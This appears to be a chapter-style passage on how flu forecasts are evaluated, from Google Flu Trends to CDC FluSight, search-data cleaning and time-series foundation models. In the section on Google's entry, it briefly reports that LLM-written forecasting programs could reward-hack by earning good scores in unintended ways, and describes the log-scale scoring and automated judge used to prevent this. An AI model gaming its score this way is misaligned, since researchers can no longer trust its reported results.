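The main requirement is that every forecast uses only data from before the date it is made. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, met this requirement by using rolling-origin evaluation on nonstationary series, none of them from GFT. They chose each method's settings by how well it forecast the latest 25 known values. Then they refitted the method to all the known values, forecast the next 25, moved forward by 25 and repeated this.

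On the city curves, it could work as follows:

1. Use the first 328 weeks, which Google filled in afterwards, only for training. Start forecasting in January 2010, when Google first published city estimates.
2. Choose the model's settings by how well it forecasts the most recent year of known data. A shorter period might contain no flu season.
3. Refit the model to all the data so far, and forecast each city one, two and four weeks ahead.
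4. Move forward one week and repeat, until the data runs out in August 2015.

If no values are missing, this gives 289 starting dates and 28,033 forecasts at each distance. Google rarely changed a city estimate after publishing it, so researchers don't need to reconstruct which figures were available on each date, as they do with CDC's data.

#### Baselines

The test needs a seasonal baseline as well as the persistence baseline. The seasonal baseline repeats the value from the same week a year earlier, matched by CDC week number. Neither baseline is more accurate in every week. For the first week of 2013, GFT's national estimate was 8.62%. Persistence repeated the previous week's 7.90% and missed by 0.72 percentage points, while the seasonal baseline repeated the 2.86% from the first week of 2012 and missed by 5.76 points.

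For 2013–14, the seasonal baseline would have forecast a repeat of the January 2013 spike, and almost any model would beat it. The average of several past years, as in the study by Xie and colleagues, is therefore a useful third baseline. Persistence is hardest to beat one week ahead and becomes easier to beat at longer forecast horizons.

#### A scaled error

Because the level of a city curve is unreliable, an average of the errors in percentage points gives too much weight to cities whose curves run high. Dividing by the error of the persistence baseline removes this effect:

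scaled errorᵢ = MAE of the model in city i ÷ MAE of persistence in city i

The model's error and the error of persistence must cover the same weeks and the same forecasting distance. A ratio of 0.8 between them means that the model's error is 20% smaller. A geometric mean is fairer than an ordinary average for combining the ratios from different cities. If a model halves the error in one city and doubles it in another, the ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, while the geometric mean is 1.

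#### A separate score for 2012–13

One extreme season can decide the overall result. Suppose a model has a mean squared error of 0.1 in each of four ordinary seasons and 2.0 in 2012–13, for an average of 0.48. A second model halves the error to 0.05 in each ordinary season, but its error in 2012–13 is 10% higher, at 2.2. Both models average 0.48, although most users would prefer the second.

Separate scores also show how much accuracy a model loses on stable data by adapting to change. Kuznetsov and Mohri tested a method that gives less weight to training data that no longer resembles the recent past. Its squared error was 4% to 35% lower than that of ARIMA, a standard family of autoregressive models, on three simulated series whose behaviour changed. On a fourth series, which was stationary, its error was 11% higher. A method like this might do well in 2012–13 and slightly worse in ordinary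 winters. The recent past would need to be defined with care for flu data, because Kuznetsov and Mohri used the last 20 values, and in October the last 20 weeks are mostly summer.

### Why 97 curves are not 97 tests

The cities' curves are far from independent. A model that misses the start of a season in Boston will probably miss it in Providence too, so beating persistence in 90 of 97 cities is weaker evidence than passing 90 independent tests.

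A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors in any two cities have a correlation of ρ, the average over 97 cities is only as precise as an average over this many independent cities:

effective number = 97 ÷ (1 + 96ρ)

The 97 cities provide about as much information as nine independent ones if ρ = 0.1, or two if ρ = 0.5. The actual correlation of forecast errors between cities is unknown, and a good model would lower it by predicting some of the variation the cities share. But Fox and Dunson found that the curves are most strongly correlated during flu seasons, when forecasts are also most likely to have large errors.

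Counting seasons is therefore safer than counting cities. The test described above contains five complete seasons, from 2010–11 to 2014–15. A model no better than persistence, with an even chance of beating it each season, would have a 1 in 32 chance of beating it in all five. So even a perfect record is only moderate evidence, and a claim based on the 97 cities in a single season is weak.

### Splits that leak the future

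Machine learning researchers often set aside a random tenth or fifth of their data for testing. With weekly curves, this leaves the weeks on both sides of most test weeks in the training data. GFT's national estimate for the week of 6 January 2013 was 10.11%. The average of the weeks before and after is 9.59%, which is off by 0.52 points. Persistence, which can use only the week before, is off by 1.49 points. On a random split, averaging the two neighbouring weeks would look nearly three times as accurate as persistence for that week, even though it takes no forecasting skill.

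In Xie and colleagues' results, TRMF had a much lower error when it filled gaps in known series (0.220) than when it forecast the final year (1.15). They presented the two as separate tasks. They made the gaps by removing whole blocks of weeks, which are harder to fill than scattered single weeks.

Holding out whole cities does not solve the problem if the same weeks from other cities stay in the training data. A model trained on Newark's curve for January 2013 already has much of the information in New York's. The overlap is even greater in files that mix geographic levels, because the state, regional and national series also include New York City. For the regions without a history, Xie and colleagues held out all of each region's data, but they do not describe holding out the same years from other regions. Their scores on that task may therefore reflect what was happening in other regions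 at the time, as well as the information in the Wikipedia articles.

Preparing the data can also cause smaller leaks. If researchers rescale a curve using its average and spread over all 620 weeks, the 2013 spike slightly affects the training data for 2010. Recalculating the scale at each forecast's starting date, using only past values, avoids this.

### Forecasting Google's mistakes

Even a test with none of these leaks measures how well a model forecasts GFT, not flu itself. In most seasons the two are related, because the curves usually rose and fell with illness. A model that times the peaks of the city curves well in ordinary winters has probably captured something about the timing of epidemics. In 2012–13, however, GFT overestimated flu, so an accurate forecast of GFT would have been a poor forecast of flu.

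The next table scores four one-week-ahead forecasts against GFT and against CDC's figure, ignoring reporting delays and revisions. It uses the national figures that Copeland and colleagues list for the four weeks from 30 December 2012 to 20 January 2013.

| Forecast | Average error against GFT (points) | Average error against CDC (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's GFT estimate | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Perfect forecast of GFT | 0 | 5.2 |
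| Last week's CDC figure | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Perfect forecast of CDC's figure | 5.2 | 0 |

A perfect forecast of GFT would have been further from the true figure for doctor visits than a forecast that repeated GFT's last value. If the four forecasts were ranked by how closely they matched GFT, a perfect forecast of CDC's figure would come last. For the same reason, a model that uses knowledge of how flu spreads could lose to a purely statistical one.

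A method can also score better on the curves partly for reasons unrelated to illness. One that adjusts quickly to a new level has an advantage after the model changed in August 2013, and forecasts for the final season partly predict how CDC's figures affected the 2014 model's output.

A good score on the 97 curves is therefore evidence that a method can handle many related seasonal series with sudden breaks, if it beats the simple baselines in several seasons. To find out whether the method can forecast flu, researchers have to score it against records of illness, which are limited for the cities. Klembczyk and colleagues had emergency department visits for 19 of the cities, but only up to 2011, before GFT's largest errors.

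## Flu forecasting since the closure, 2016 to 2026

Researchers mostly judged GFT after the fact, and each study chose its own period, baseline and version of the data. FluSight, CDC's forecasting exercise, is a stricter test. Teams submit forecasts every week, before anyone knows the outcome, and CDC scores them all the same way. According to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), the exercise has taken place every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when there was little flu.

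Teams that submit forecasts live can't use hindsight. A team forecasting in January can't use revisions that CDC will make to its figures in March, or tune its model to a peak that hasn't happened yet. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) is about the leakage of revised data into retrospective forecasts.

### From flu-like illness to hospital admissions

Until 2019–20 the teams forecast ILI. Since 2021–22 they have forecast weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza, up to four weeks ahead, nationally and for each state.

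Unlike ILI, the new target excludes other respiratory viruses, and because it is a count rather than a share of visits, a drop in other visits at Christmas can't inflate it. But it covers only severe cases, and it depends on hospitals reporting their admissions. Reporting became mandatory in February 2022, but the requirement lapsed from late April to the end of October 2024. In CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), 26 states had complete data for the latest week from fewer than 80% of their hospitals.

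*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten seasons of forecasts, six for ILI and four for admissions. In the ILI seasons, statistical models generally did better than machine learning models and mechanistic models (which simulate how infection spreads). That advantage has not been consistent since the target changed to admissions. CDC's ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, was the most reliable performer and was among the best every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, though the association was statistically significant in only four seasons.

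### Scoring a range instead of a number

FluSight teams submit ranges, called prediction intervals, as well as a central estimate. A 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time. Li and Rodríguez (2025) explain in *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting* that the CDC requires intervals at several levels and rejects forecasts whose intervals cross, such as a 50% interval that extends beyond the 95% one.

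The main measure of accuracy is the weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better. Each interval gets a score of its own:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome from the interval)

Here l and u are the ends of the interval, and α is the probability that it leaves out, so α is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% one. The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. A wide interval therefore costs something every week, while a narrow one costs a great deal when it misses. With m for the median forecast, y for the outcome and K for the number of intervals,

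WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × interval scoreₖ] ÷ (K + ½)

For a forecast with a median and no intervals, the formula reduces to the absolute error.

Suppose a team forecasts 12,000 admissions, with a 50% interval of 9,000 to 15,000 and a 95% interval of 4,000 to 24,000, and the actual number is 10,000.

1. The median is off by 2,000, and half of that is 1,000.
2. The 50% interval is 6,000 wide and contains the outcome, so it adds 0.25 × 6,000 = 1,500.
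3. The 95% interval is 20,000 wide and contains the outcome, so it adds 0.025 × 20,000 = 500.
4. The sum is 3,000. Dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 1,200.

A more confident team gives the same median but intervals of 11,000 to 13,000 and 9,000 to 15,000. The table compares the two invented forecasts for three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | WIS, wide intervals | WIS, narrow intervals |
|---|---|---|
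| 12,000 | 800 | 260 |
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 1,060 |
| 27,000 | 9,800 | 13,660 |

The confident team scores better unless admissions surge. Over a season, a team scores best if it is as confident as its past accuracy justifies.

CDC compares each model with a persistence baseline for weekly admissions. Relative WIS is a model's score relative to the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the model did better. If the baseline had scored 1,500 in the example, the first team's relative WIS would be 0.8.

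Some rankings are based on scores calculated from the logarithms of admissions. On the ordinary scale, a forecast of 20,000 when the outcome is 10,000 has an error a hundred times as large as a forecast of 200 when the outcome is 100. On the log scale the two errors are equal, so small states and quiet weeks count as much as large states and peaks. A model can therefore rank differently on the two scales. Hines and colleagues used the log scale for the hospital seasons.

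### The 2025–26 season

CDC collected forecasts from 22 November 2025 to 20 May 2026. Thirty-four teams entered 53 models, and CDC assessed the 39 that had submitted at least 75% of the required forecasts. The season was moderate. Hospital admissions began to rise in mid-November and peaked at over 40,000 in the week ending 27 December.

The table compares the results with those from the first two seasons of hospital admission forecasts, which Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*.

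| Season | Models assessed | Models better than the baseline | Rank of CDC's ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 23 | 6 | 2nd |
| 2022–23 | 18 | 12 | 5th |
| 2025–26 | 39 | 12, in every jurisdiction | 7th |

The criterion in the last row is stricter, because a model had to beat the baseline in all 50 states, in Washington DC and nationally. The figure of 12 therefore doesn't mean that the field got worse. But in 2021–22 about three-quarters of the models did no better overall than repeating the last number, so GFT was not unusual in doing worse than that rule.

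The ensemble finished seventh, but nobody knew in November which six models would finish above it. A health department would probably have done better using the ensemble than picking one of the 39 models at random.

The ensemble was weakest when admissions changed quickly. Its 50% and 95% intervals missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. This may be partly because CDC's ensemble takes the median of the models' forecasts. Suppose three models each forecast 40,000 admissions in one week and 25,000 in the other two, but each puts the peak in a different week. The median is then 25,000 in all three weeks, with no peak.

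Single models have the same difficulty, though. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports on eight models that predicted doctor visits and hospital admissions in real time. Most beat simple benchmarks, but many predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early, in one case in late January instead of mid-February. The Christmas break, which had also complicated comparisons with GFT, made some nowcasts too high in early January.

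Forecasts can be very uncertain even after the peak. On 11 February 2026, the CDC forecast between 4,100 and 24,000 flu hospital admissions for the week ending 28 February, a nearly sixfold range. A hospital could infer that admissions would probably fall, but not how many beds it would need.

### Google's entry

A Google model ranked first in 2025–26, Google's first season in FluSight. Shamsi (2026) announced the result in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* on the day CDC published its evaluation. CDC lists the entry as Google_SAI-FluEns, from a team named Google Science AI.

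Google's researchers did not write the forecasting models by hand. They used a tool named Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), in which a large language model writes and improves programs. A user gives it a description of the problem, data and a score to maximise, as Google Research's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered Empirical Research Assistance* explains. The search then runs roughly as follows:

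1. The language model writes a program that makes forecasts.
2. The system runs the program on past data and calculates its score.
3. The system picks one of the programs written so far to develop further. It favours high scores but also tries branches that it has explored little.
4. The language model rewrites that program, sometimes using ideas from published research, and the cycle repeats.

Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) used this method for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*. The search produced several kinds of models, which they combined into an ensemble. They also had to guard against reward hacking, in which a program earns a good score in a way its designers didn't intend. Scoring on a log scale prevented this in tests on past data. A separate automated judge checked that programs meant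 to follow an epidemiological theory did so.

Searching for programs this way carries the same risk of chance matches as GFT's selection from 50 million queries. A system that can write unlimited programs will produce far more candidates than there are past flu seasons to test them on, so some will fit those seasons by luck. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that nine of the generated models did worse than the baseline in an earlier test on COVID-19.

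A live season is the right check on this, because no program could have been selected for how well it fit that season's data. Martinson and colleagues report that their ensemble consistently matched or beat CDC's ensembles for all three diseases. Google Research (2026) had already reported in April that the entry was at or near the top of public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. Nicholas Reich, who runs those leaderboards, consulted on the project and co-authored the paper, so CDC's evaluation is more independent. The results still cover only one season, and a rank doesn't show how large the lead was.

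Google Research's account does not mention search data as an input, so the win is not evidence that searches help forecast flu, even though Google also ran GFT. Unlike GFT, the entry was scored by outsiders from the start.

### What happened to the search data

Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) write in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* that researchers outside Google mostly depend on Google Trends, and that the quality of its data has declined. Santillana and Yang previously worked on ARGO, the model that combines search data with past ILI data.

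Google Trends calculates its figures from a random sample of searches. It draws a new sample each day, so figures for the same term and weeks can differ when downloaded on different days. The noise is worst for rare terms and small states. If a sample contains k searches for a term, the typical sampling error is about 1/√k of the value, which is 1% for 10,000 searches but 20% for 25. Averaging several downloads would reduce the noise, but requests on the same day return the same sample, and a forecaster with a weekly deadline can't wait several days for new ones.

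Google Trends also reports zero when a term has too few searches, to protect users' privacy. At the start of 2024, the number of zeros in Djorno and colleagues' data rose by 40%. For "nasal congestion" in Alaska, the share of zeros more than doubled between downloads in February and April that year.

Google has also changed how it collects the data, in 2011, 2016 and 2022. After a change to its sampling in January 2022, it reported higher search volumes, so figures from before and after that date are not directly comparable. A forecasting model that uses both sets of figures is exposed to drift caused by the data service alone.

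Frequent refitting only partly solves the problem. A model with ARGO's 104-week window would have mixed the two kinds of data until January 2024, about when the number of zeros jumped. In 2019, Google also closed Google Correlate, which ARGO's designers had used to find search terms.

### Cleaning the data before using it

Djorno and colleagues started with 161 flu-related terms and topics, most of them from ARGO, and added related queries until they had about 500 per state. They then prepared the data in three steps.

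The first step deals with the zeros by grouping terms whose volumes rise and fall together and combining the searches within each group. Several terms that are each too rare for Google to report can together exceed the privacy threshold, and the larger total also has less sampling noise.

Next they smoothed each series with a spline, a flexible curve f that minimises

Σₜ (xₜ − f(t))² + λ ∫ f″(t)² dt

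where xₜ is the search volume in week t. The first term keeps the curve close to the data. The second penalises sharp bends, and a larger λ gives a smoother curve. They fitted the curve again for every forecast date, using only the data available by then. Several earlier studies had smoothed the whole series at once, which leaks future data into the test. A moving average of past weeks avoids that problem but shifts the peak later.

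The last step removed long-term trends, which may have come from changes in vocabulary or in Google's methods. Depending on the series, the researchers subtracted a straight line or a curve, or replaced each value with its change since the week before. They then kept only the series that correlated well with hospital admissions.

They tested the result with ARIMAX, an autoregressive model that also accepts outside inputs. Adding the cleaned search data improved forecast accuracy by 58% nationally and by 24% for states, compared with the same kind of model without searches. The raw data made the forecasts worse.

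The last finding matters most for anyone who wants to use Google Trends today, because a researcher who simply downloaded the series and added them to a model could reasonably have concluded that searches no longer help. The gains are less certain, because the test was retrospective and few seasons of mandatory hospital reporting exist. A model that beats the same model without search data may also still be far from the top of FluSight. The smaller gain for states fits the results of ARGO's successors.

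Search data still has a small advantage in speed. CDC publishes hospital admissions with a delay of about a week, while by Wednesday Google Trends already has data for the first days of the current week. In *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks*, Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues (2026), a group that again includes Santillana and Yang, combine search trends with official data to predict when outbreaks will begin. Models based only on past values tend to predict the start of an outbreak late.

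### Seventeen models on regional flu data

*Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 neural network models that forecast flu without search data. It uses about twenty years of CDC's ILI figures for the ten federal health regions, up to early 2025. The models were trained on the earlier part of each region's series and forecast the later part one to four weeks ahead, using the figures available at the time.

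They chose these forecast horizons because the 24- to 60-week horizons in the "ILI" machine learning benchmark leave few independent test periods and are of little use to a health department.

Some of the models were foundation models, which their developers first train on large collections of other time series. The table gives the mean squared error for a selection of the models and for ARIMA, which Jafari and colleagues included for comparison.

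| Model | Average | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.962 | 0.145 | 0.558 | 1.163 | 1.981 |
| TimeLLM | 0.724 | 0.394 | 0.617 | 0.835 | 1.050 |
| Chronos-T5-base | 0.683 | 0.151 | 0.483 | 0.850 | 1.247 |
| LSTM, one week at a time | 0.478 | 0.121 | 0.358 | 0.605 | 0.829 |
| LSTM, four weeks at once | 0.449 | 0.145 | 0.350 | 0.564 | 0.735 |
| PatchTST | 0.439 | 0.129 | 0.355 | 0.548 | 0.722 |
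| PatchTST, pretrained on hospital data | 0.412 | 0.124 | 0.331 | 0.515 | 0.678 |
| MultiFoundationCore | 0.382 | 0.118 | 0.306 | 0.475 | 0.627 |

MultiFoundationCore, which Jafari and colleagues developed themselves, combines the output of several pretrained models. It had the lowest error at every distance. PatchTST, which processes a series in short segments, came next. TimeLLM and Chronos, the models based most closely on language processing, did worse. TimeLLM adapts a language model to numerical data, and Chronos turns values into tokens, as a language model does with words.

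The choice of model matters little for forecasts one week ahead. MultiFoundationCore's squared error is 19% lower than ARIMA's, or about 10% lower in RMSE. Four weeks ahead, its squared error is 68% lower, and ARIMA is barely better than always predicting the historical average. The main comparison has no persistence baseline, which would repeat the last observed value, so it doesn't show how much of the short-range accuracy comes from ILI changing slowly.

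The two versions of LSTM, an older type of neural network, show why the gap widens. The version that forecasts one week at a time is more accurate than the other for the first week but less accurate by the third, because its errors build up. The same happened with the step-by-step methods tested on GFT's curves.

Pretraining PatchTST on hospital admissions for flu lowered its average error by 6%, and pretraining it on road traffic in California lowered the error by 4%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on time series in general, rather than on flu data in particular.

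Jafari and colleagues also tested how often a model needs refitting. Refitting PatchTST every 10 weeks instead of every 200 lowered its average error from 0.439 to 0.422, or about 4%. Going without updates put GFT's accuracy at much greater risk because, unlike PatchTST, GFT did not base its estimates on recent ILI data.

That comparison used older versions of Chronos. *Chronos-2* (2026) tests a newer version on European data against the ensemble of a forecasting hub run by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. The model had no training on the task and used only each series' past values. It was competitive with the ensemble at short range and more accurate at longer range, especially for acute respiratory infections, a broader category than ILI. The hub's teams had forecast live, while the test of Chronos-2 was apparently retrospective, so a season of live submissions would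 be a fairer comparison.
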